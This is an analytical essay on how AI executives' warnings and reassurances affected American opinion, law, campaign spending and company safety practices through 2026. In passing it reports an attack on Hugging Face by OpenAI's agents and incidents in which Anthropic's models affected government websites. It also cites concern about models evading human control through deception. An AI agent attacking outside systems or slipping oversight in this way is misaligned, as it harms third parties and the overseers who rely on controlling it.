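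Gallup's results by age strengthen the case. The share of adults under 30 who expect job losses rose from 62% to 75% in a year. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, faster than in any other age group, and their trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%. Young people are the ones looking for the entry-level jobs that AI is supposed to replace. But this is still a correlation between groups, and young adults may have turned against AI for other reasons, such as what it has done to their education.

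Executives may have contributed to this fear. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work came out in May 2025, just after Quinnipiac's first reading. If any warning from an AI leader has recently changed American opinion, this forecast is a more likely cause than talk of extinction. But layoffs were also in the news, and Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, could see the threat without a chief executive's warning. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), he said he could picture self-driving lorries running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night.

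Data centres are a newer grievance. In a Politico poll, 37% of people would support a new one in their area and 28% would oppose it, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. The same poll found that 29% were most concerned about electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents were probably thinking of data centres in particular, since so many chose blackouts, and the ranking may not hold for AI in general. By the summer of 2026, 49% of Americans opposed a data centre near them, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect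 on the environment.

None of this can explain the jump in 2023, when few people had heard of data centres, but it could help explain why opinion has not recovered as people got used to the technology. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that use rose, with the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives falling from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November.

Worries about children are widespread, but it is harder to tell when they began. In a 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development, 84% about misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. People were already complaining about social media's effects on children, misinformation and privacy long before chatbots, which fits Amodei's view that AI has inherited an older distrust.

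Pew's first survey on this question also supports him. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, twice the 18% who were more excited than concerned. Chief executives' warnings in 2023 can't have caused that. But the ratio is now nearly six to one, so earlier suspicion doesn't explain all of today's concern.

The last rival explanation is that AI itself did alarming things. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The August poll came before Coxon and Amodei gave their warnings in September, so those warnings did not cause the rise. But the poll came after the attack on Hugging Face and a year and a half of layoffs, lawsuits and rising bills, and almost any of these could have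 caused the anger.

### What people say they are afraid of

The scenario most people call "doom", in which uncontrollable machines harm humanity, does not seem to be the public's main worry about AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 33% of respondents were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm. This is some evidence that warnings about uncontrollable machines are not behind the fear. But executives have also warned about people misusing AI, most notably when Amodei talked about biological weapons, so their warnings could still have contributed.

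Fear of extinction also doesn't seem to matter much to people when they vote. Jain found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction was likely, only about one in fourteen (2% of all voters) ranked AI that high. AI's low ranking is a reason to doubt that talk of extinction drives the everyday hostility to AI. Jain's poll was in late May and early June, though, and news since then could have led voters to rank AI higher.

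People can also tell a pollster that something is "likely" without meaning it as a careful estimate of probability. Someone who truly expected AI to kill their children would presumably rank it as a bigger concern than petrol prices.

### Countries that heard the same warnings

Amodei, Altman and Musk speak to a worldwide audience, but reactions differ by region. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Americans are among the gloomiest. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most of them called AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive.

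Gallup noticed a similar pattern in September and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". People tended to be more afraid of what AI would do in wealthy countries where many use it every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This makes it hard to argue that people fear AI only because they haven't tried it.

The differences between countries show that the warnings alone don't determine how people feel about AI. Something local also matters a great deal, perhaps the job market, the power grid or trust in institutions. But the differences don't show that the warnings are harmless. People in Ohio have probably heard far more of Amodei than people in Jakarta have, and the same warning may do more damage where people are already suspicious. To rule out harm, researchers would need to know how much news of the warnings reached each country.

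*Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Japan and Britain in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people in general also tended to trust AI. Fear of AI was more strongly associated with distrust of it in Britain than in Japan. In Japan, people who believed AI would replace their own job trusted it more, but in Britain there was no such connection. Perhaps the Japanese respondents who thought AI was good enough to do their job also thought it was good enough to rely on.

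Americans' views of AI also differ by party, even though Democrats and Republicans heard the same executives. In June, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By late September, the parties were 22 points apart on a different question, whether AI was moving too fast. President Trump opposes a slowdown and has called fear of AI a hoax, and Republicans may be taking their lead from him. If so, politicians' reactions to a warning can affect public opinion as much as the warning itself.

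### Trust and support for regulation

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People with more trust in AI companies, or in AI itself, tended to give less support to both soft regulation, such as slowing AI development, and strong regulation, such as banning some systems. People who trusted government more, or who thought AI was risky, tended to support both kinds more.

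Bullock and colleagues surveyed everyone at one point in time, so their results cannot establish that warnings destroy trust in companies and that the loss of trust creates demand for regulation. Trusting a company might make people see less need for rules. But people who already want AI slowed down might lose trust in companies that keep speeding up. Or a third factor, such as a person's general attitude to business, might produce both opinions.

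A made-up example shows how the third possibility works. Of 1,000 people, half like business and half are wary of it. Among those who like business, 60% trust AI companies and 40% want AI slowed. Among the wary, 20% trust the companies and 80% want AI slowed. Within each half, trust makes no difference to whether people want AI slowed.

| | People who trust AI companies | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
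| Like business | 300, of whom 120 want AI slowed | 200, of whom 80 want AI slowed |
| Wary of business | 100, of whom 80 want AI slowed | 400, of whom 320 want AI slowed |
| Everyone | 200 of 400, or 50% | 400 of 600, or 67% |

A pollster who saw only the bottom row would find that people who trust the companies are 17 points less likely to want a slowdown, even though changing someone's trust would change nothing else. Researchers can adjust only for the attitudes they have measured, and they never measure all of them. The connection with trust in companies may also vary by country, since the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* did not find it. Researchers could at least learn which opinion changed first by interviewing the same people before and after a big warning and comparing those who heard it with those who did not.

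The link with trust in government also makes it hard to predict what Americans will support, because they trust the government so little. Two-thirds told CBS News they doubt that government policy will ensure people use AI appropriately, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither party can be trusted to handle AI. Yet 86% told Quinnipiac that they support making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Perhaps the word "independent" made the idea more attractive to people who trust neither the companies nor Congress.

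How much people want to slow AI down depends heavily on the options a poll gives them. When Politico asked whether AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, 48% agreed. Quinnipiac offered several options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who accept a pause would probably settle for a slowdown.

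### What Anthropic's staff expect

The public and the people who build AI disagree most about its future. *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reports the results of Anthropic's August survey of its own staff and American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

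That agreement is evidence against the theory that people would warm to AI if companies explained it better, at least if explaining means showing them what it can do now, which they already seem to know. The gap concerns things that have not happened yet. Anthropic's employees have inside knowledge about these, but they also own shares in the company and work with people who think as they do. Pew found a comparable gap in its 2024 survey, in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

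The gap also affects how people interpret a warning. To people inside Anthropic, "this could cure most diseases or go terribly wrong" describes a risk taken for an enormous potential benefit. Most of the public do not expect AI to make even one Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so they are likely to focus on the risk and the cost of electricity.

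## Has the industry's alarm or reassurance changed the law?

AI executives' warnings have often won lawmakers' attention and helped to produce some bills. But by early December 2026, the warnings had led to very little binding law in the United States, where most frontier companies have their headquarters. Reassurance has been more successful, partly because the people who offer it usually want lawmakers to leave AI alone, as Congress does with most technology anyway.

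### From a speech to a statute

Executives' public statements can influence the law in several ways. They may prompt a legislative committee to hold a hearing on AI instead of another subject. They may make AI matter more to voters, whom legislators are then reluctant to ignore. They may help a legislator who already wants a rule but fears looking like a crank, since she can point out that the people who build the technology are worried too. Companies also lobby directly by meeting officials, suggesting amendments and funding election campaigns, and their requests do not always match their public statements.

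Dates can show that a warning came too late to influence a bill, but they can't prove that an earlier warning did. An official text that quotes a warning is better evidence, though politicians also quote things to justify what they had already decided. Legislators' own accounts are more direct evidence of their motives, if they are candid. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar places where executives gave weaker warnings, but the available comparisons are rough because warnings from executives like Dario Amodei reach anyone with an internet connection.

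### Washington and Bletchley in 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to license the most capable AI systems. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was the harm that already worried Blumenthal most. In September, he and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body, but Congress never passed such a law.

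President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023, without Congress, that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of its safety tests. The order's opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, but not extinction. Its definition of the most worrying models, though, includes those that could evade human control through deception, which is much closer to the executives' warnings. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, described other influences to the Associated Press, saying that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

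The link is clearest in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 24 May 2023. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and on 7 June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech a few days before it opened, he quoted the statement, though he added that people should not lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

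The Bletchley declaration was not legally binding. The most lasting initiative to accompany it was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation. Sunak's government had announced £100 million for the institute's forerunner in April, before the extinction statement, so the warnings probably contributed more to the summit than to the institute.

The American order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

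### The European Union started earlier

Europe would almost certainly have had an AI law without any warnings of doom. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few company leaders were publicly warning about AI. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on fields such as hiring and policing. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out and months before the best-known warnings, national governments agreed on a draft that covered general-purpose AI.

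The warnings may have changed part of the EU's AI Act. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act wrote that they disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming statements, but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the extinction statement to the Parliament. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the final Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the risks it lists include models that copy themselves and problems of human control.

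But documents obtained by *Time* magazine show that OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In May 2023, the same month he asked American senators to introduce licences for AI, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, largely to protect European start-ups.

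The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start fining developers of those models a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, most of them until December 2027 at the latest. That month Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, referred to a "watered down EU AI Act". The proposal left the duties on the largest models mostly unchanged, and in 2026 Axios still counted the Act among the European laws "tripping up" American companies.

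### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had released the extinction statement, was one of the bill's sponsors, so in this case a warning led fairly directly to a bill. Wiener also cited the companies' own words in the bill's defense, arguing that he was only holding them to tests they had already promised.

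He got less help from the companies than their statements might have led him to expect.

| Company | Public message around that time | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious dangers and great benefits | Asked for amendments, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Possible extinction in 2023, abundance by late 2024 | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Lobbied to let companies comply by following federal or European rules |
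| Google | AI's risks are as serious as climate change | Opposed it | No public endorsement |
| Meta | Doomsday talk is irresponsible | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
| xAI | Grave danger | Elon Musk supported it | No public endorsement |

Leaders of OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement, yet both companies opposed the first major American bill aimed at preventing AI catastrophes. A person can fear catastrophe and still oppose a particular bill, and OpenAI's argument that national security belongs to the federal government was reasonable. That argument became less persuasive in 2025, when Altman told the Senate that requiring federal approval for releases would be disastrous. Musk's support for the bill is better evidence of conviction, because his company xAI would have had to comply with it.

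Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a small model might be just as harmful. Earlier that month, he had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on the state's AI industry.

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of academics whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. Newsom signed that bill exactly a year after his veto. Large developers must now publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state cannot stop them from releasing a model. The academics seem to have influenced the law more than any executive did, though Anthropic's endorsement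 made it harder for other companies to call the bill unworkable.

New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass all three laws. That is the company's own estimate of its influence, and the bills' sponsors might give the company less credit.

### China, innovation and pre-emption

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Executives had hoped their warnings would make regulation respectable, but Vance said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent.

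The companies' growing optimism suited this turn in policy, but the dates suggest that it wasn't the cause. In July 2024, before Altman had published any of his most optimistic essays, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and very capable model, which made competition with China look urgent. OpenAI cited this competition in March when it urged the White House to override state AI laws. By September the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was calling the race with China a "business strategy" that he would judge by the market share of American chips and models, according to Axios (2025).

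The largest fight was over pre-emption, in which a national rule overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt failed that autumn. As Quartz reported, it failed twice in five months, although Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. (The companies lobbied about much else with that money.)

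Concern about extinction played little part in the ban's defeat. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who turned against the ban at the last moment, said that states had to be able to protect children and creative artists until Congress did. By then popular anger about AI was growing faster than many in either party had expected, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

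In December Trump did by executive order part of what Congress had refused to legislate. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. Earlier that month, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said in Washington that state-by-state rules would halt the industry. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as delivering "a key priority of the industry" against the wishes of most voters. The order is the best example of the industry getting what it wanted through reassurance and lobbying, but a president cannot repeal a state's law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks later.

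By mid-2026 the White House had reversed course slightly, with an order that gave government a somewhat larger role in AI. In his June essay, Amodei thanked the administration for the order and attributed policymakers' new openness to evidence of what AI could do, above all from Claude Mythos Preview. If he was right, this evidence persuaded policymakers after three years of warnings had not. Huang kept arguing the other side, and in July he urged policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

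### The autumn of 2026

Lawmakers reacted quickly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. By the following afternoon, according to Axios, Senator Chris Murphy had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Representative Don Beyer wrote that he hoped "warnings like these" would help his colleagues see the need for broad, swift regulation.

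Beyer comes about as close as any legislator to crediting the warnings, but he hoped they would persuade other people. People in Washington were also already nervous about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Hawley began investigating that week. A researcher who had just quit, not a chief executive, set off this round of alarm.

The chief executives had less success with the politicians who could act. After Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September and Altman and Musk agreed, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him, ABC News reported. Democrats held briefings. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". His Republican colleague Rick Scott listed what Congress had failed to do about budgets and elections, and asked, "So you think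 we're going to get AI done?" Scott's explanation for the inaction does not depend on how the companies framed AI. Congress has also repeatedly stalled on a bipartisan bill to protect children online, even though the harm is widely accepted.

The strictest proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Amodei's essay did not inspire it, since Sanders had already proposed a ban by 10 September, and Amodei also opposes stopping AI. Doom framing can lead legislators to propose much stricter limits than the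 executives who use it want.

By October, both parties were complaining about the executives. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers were tired of hearing about prosperity and doom in turn, sometimes at the same public appearance. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary", and his colleague John Curtis said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI's value. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected to billionaires making decisions about everyone's safety. The two Republicans wanted less alarm or better salesmanship, while Khanna wanted to take safety decisions away from the companies, regardless of their message.

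Anthropic made its own position harder to follow. Curi reports that Amodei attended a White House meeting in late September without mentioning that the company's models had caused incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, and one of them accused it of "hiding the ball". The company replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. It then published a draft bill that would have pre-empted state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed until then. Its head of public affairs soon retreated from parts of the draft. The bill defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths, and this threshold caused an outcry, though California's law already uses a similar one.

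On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would again let states go further than Washington. The plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

OpenAI has changed course too. An article that the campaign group Encode AI reposted describes the company as backing tougher state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. But Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, told Curi's readers that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI's call in November for limits on superintelligence had not become a bill by early December.

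### Campaign money and the midterms

Companies and their leaders also tried to influence who was elected. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by political groups focused on AI in the 2026 elections. The industry-backed side spent $27.9 million, and the side that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

Frontier companies and their leaders paid for both the "industry" and "safety" sides, so those names are misleading. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single federal law to replace state laws, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network supports candidates who want binding rules for frontier companies. A few weeks after the election, Brockman and Altman called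 for limits on superintelligence. Meta has backed its own groups, one of which spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Most candidates backed in close races by the side favoring light regulation lost.

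| Group | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state ones | Lost all three competitive races it entered, by Gage's count, and won in safe seats |
| Public First network | Binding rules, with support from both parties | Its four leading Democrats won, and four of its five leading Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Defeat candidates close to the AI industry | All their targets lost |

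In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts only one of Leading the Future's races as competitive, the South Carolina Senate race, which the group also lost. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The candidates' party explains these results at least as well as AI does. Public First made the same case for regulation through candidates of both parties, and nearly all its Democrats won while nearly all its Republicans lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance claim eleven defeats between them, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people they beat were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate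 from that of the Democratic wave. Win rates can also mislead because, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, cryptocurrency and AI groups both supported candidates who were certain to win, which makes a group look powerful at little cost.

The advertisements did not always concern AI, either. In the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and cryptocurrency industries often lost, and their advertising only occasionally mentioned their own business, according to Fortune (2026). Voters who saw it may not have known that AI was involved. Bores, whom Leading the Future had singled out as a warning to others, did lose his primary for a New York congressional seat in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores does not, and OpenAI's incoming head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, suggested the industry might have been better off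 with Bores.

Commentators disagree about whether AI moved many votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. His view fits the earlier evidence better. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Fortune (2026) reported in June, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. The exit poll also does not show that AI changed votes, since voters can call an issue a major factor and still choose their usual party.

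Groups that wanted less regulation may have unintentionally made AI a more visible issue to voters through a year of campaign spending, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed. Candidates could then campaign against the industry's political spending itself, and Murphy told Curi that Democrats should make it an issue.

The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, with subpoenas, document requests and questions about how developers test their models. It tells clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any they make match what they tell Congress. Hashim expects a law in the first few months of 2027 that would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. That would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, a pending bipartisan House bill. With 55 or 56 senators, Democrats would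 still need a few Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill.

### Attention, bills and binding rules

| Episode | Attention gained | Bills or proposals | Binding rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of 2023 | Hearings, and an international summit | Outline for licensing | US reporting order, since rescinded |
| EU AI Act | Extinction statement read in the European Parliament | Proposed in 2021, before the warnings | Yes, with extra duties for the largest models |
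| California | National debate over SB 1047 | SB 1047 and SB 53 | SB 53, mainly on disclosure |
| Optimism and competition with China, 2025 | Summits and hearings about winning the race | Two attempts to block state laws | None from Congress, but an order to challenge state laws |
| Slowdown calls of 2026 | Reactions from both parties within two days | Superintelligence ban, company outlines | None |

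Congress can pass a law about AI when the harm is familiar. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. The House passed it 409 to 2. Parents and teenage victims had campaigned for it, and supporting it didn't require believing a forecast about AI. Voters have also made rules directly. In November they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, according to Gage.

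The comparison is not quite fair to the doomsayers, because a law against fake nude pictures costs AI companies very little and a town can refuse a data centre on its own, whereas a limit on frontier models would threaten some of the richest companies in the world. Still, it suggests that laws can pass without a dramatic warning, and that such warnings have not been enough so far to get laws passed.

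Exaggerated alarm about AI may be reaching hearings more than the law reflects. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who has testified to congressional committees, wrote that lawmakers of both parties had asked him many questions based on exaggerated claims, such as the immediate disappearance of entire jobs (Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). Altman's 2023 hearing was much the same.

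### Whom the rules burden

If executives raise the alarm to capture regulation, they should support rules that hurt their competitors more than their own companies. Altman's 2023 call for licensing fits that prediction best, although he also asked senators to spare small companies and open-source developers. By 2025 he opposed the same kind of approval, even though OpenAI was richer and could have afforded it more easily.

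SB 1047 does not fit the regulatory capture explanation well. The bill covered only very expensive models, and most of the companies that could afford to build them fought it, despite their warnings of extinction. This looks more like lobbying that conflicted with their public warnings than like capture.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply in full only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Amodei cites as proof that such laws can spare small firms. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute this. A narrower concern is that compliance could take a larger share of revenue from companies just above the threshold. If it cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of it, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Anthropic was already publishing much of what SB 53 requires, so it gave up little by endorsing the law. But the law also binds Anthropic,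 and a company that wanted to use it against start-ups probably wouldn't have backed a version that exempts most of them.

Pre-emption is different because it relieves companies of rules. Leading the Future, OpenAI and Nvidia's chief executive have all argued for it, mostly by talking about innovation and China. Capture means rules that serve the companies they regulate, so a weak national law that cancels stronger state laws would count, and reassurance is the natural way to argue for it. Anthropic's October draft would have served the company similarly, by replacing state laws with a federal law that Anthropic had written.

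Anthropic would benefit most clearly from rules concerning China. In July Amodei called for tighter controls on advanced chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Both measures would hold back Chinese companies that give away models competing with Claude, and neither would restrict Anthropic. There are serious security reasons for such controls, and Amodei has given them for years. Huang, who opposes letting fear drive policy, would lose sales if chip controls tightened.

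## Do companies that sound the alarm behave more safely?

Because there is so little binding law, most of what AI companies do about danger is still voluntary. Anthropic's leaders warn about it more than almost anyone, and the company gets the best safety ratings. But xAI gets some of the worst, even though its owner, Elon Musk, has been warning for longer. Across the industry, warnings and safe practices are weakly correlated at best, and there are too few companies to rule out chance.

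### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check at least six kinds of safety practice, though a company can do any of them in a way that achieves little.

| Practice | What outsiders can check | How a company can do it without becoming much safer |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Which dangerous abilities it covers, and what the company will do if a model has them | Keep the thresholds vague, or let executives override them |
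| Testing before release | Which dangers the company looked for, and how hard | Test for a narrow set of dangers |
| Outside access | Who examined the model, for how long, and who could edit the findings | Choose friendly evaluators, or cut what they write |
| Incident reporting | Whether the company disclosed an accident before somebody else did | Report only minor accidents |
| Delayed releases | Whether a launch slipped, and the reason given | Describe a commercial delay as a safety measure |
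| Kept commitments | Old promises against later conduct | Promise little, or rewrite a promise before it matters |

Commitments are the hardest to compare, because a company cannot break commitments it hasn't made. Anthropic has written detailed rules for itself and then loosened some of them, while Mistral, a French developer, has published no such framework.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the same eight promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average company scored a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, was only 17%. OpenAI got its top score at about the time Sam Altman was turning optimistic, which counts slightly against the idea that the gloomiest companies are the most careful. But the researchers could score only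 what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would have scored badly.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators. They drew on company documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance.

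None of the nine companies did well. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None had run controlled experiments on how much its flagship model would help people do serious harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely inside the company for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

A company can worry sincerely about extinction and still have trouble accounting for how its product is used now. Anthropic ranked first, but reviewers objected to its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

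The overall grades are unsuitable for comparing what companies say with what they do, because they partly measure what companies say. One indicator gives companies credit when their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and talk about them often, specifically and prominently. The reviewers gave one grade per domain and chose their own weights within it, so that indicator can't be removed on its own. The comparison has to leave out the whole information sharing domain, even though it also covers useful matters such as incident reporting.

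The grades are probably still somewhat circular, because the reviewers knew which company they were grading and received all the evidence, including several pages of leaders' statements about extreme risk. Some reviewers are well known for their own warnings, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. They might give the benefit of the doubt to a company that shares their fears, though they gave Musk's company little of it.

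### Alarm and practice compared

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks.

The alarm ranking below covers seven of the nine companies. It omits DeepSeek because its chief executive rarely speaks publicly, and Alibaba Cloud because its leaders rarely mention extreme risk. The ranking reflects what leaders had said by June 2026, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

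Amodei ranks first because his warnings are the most frequent and detailed. Musk is second, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who often discusses extreme risks in interviews, and then Altman, who had become much calmer. The head of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is fifth, having signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though the company says little about the subject. Mark Zuckerberg is sixth. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", is last. This ranking is a judgement, and another reader might swap people in adjacent places.

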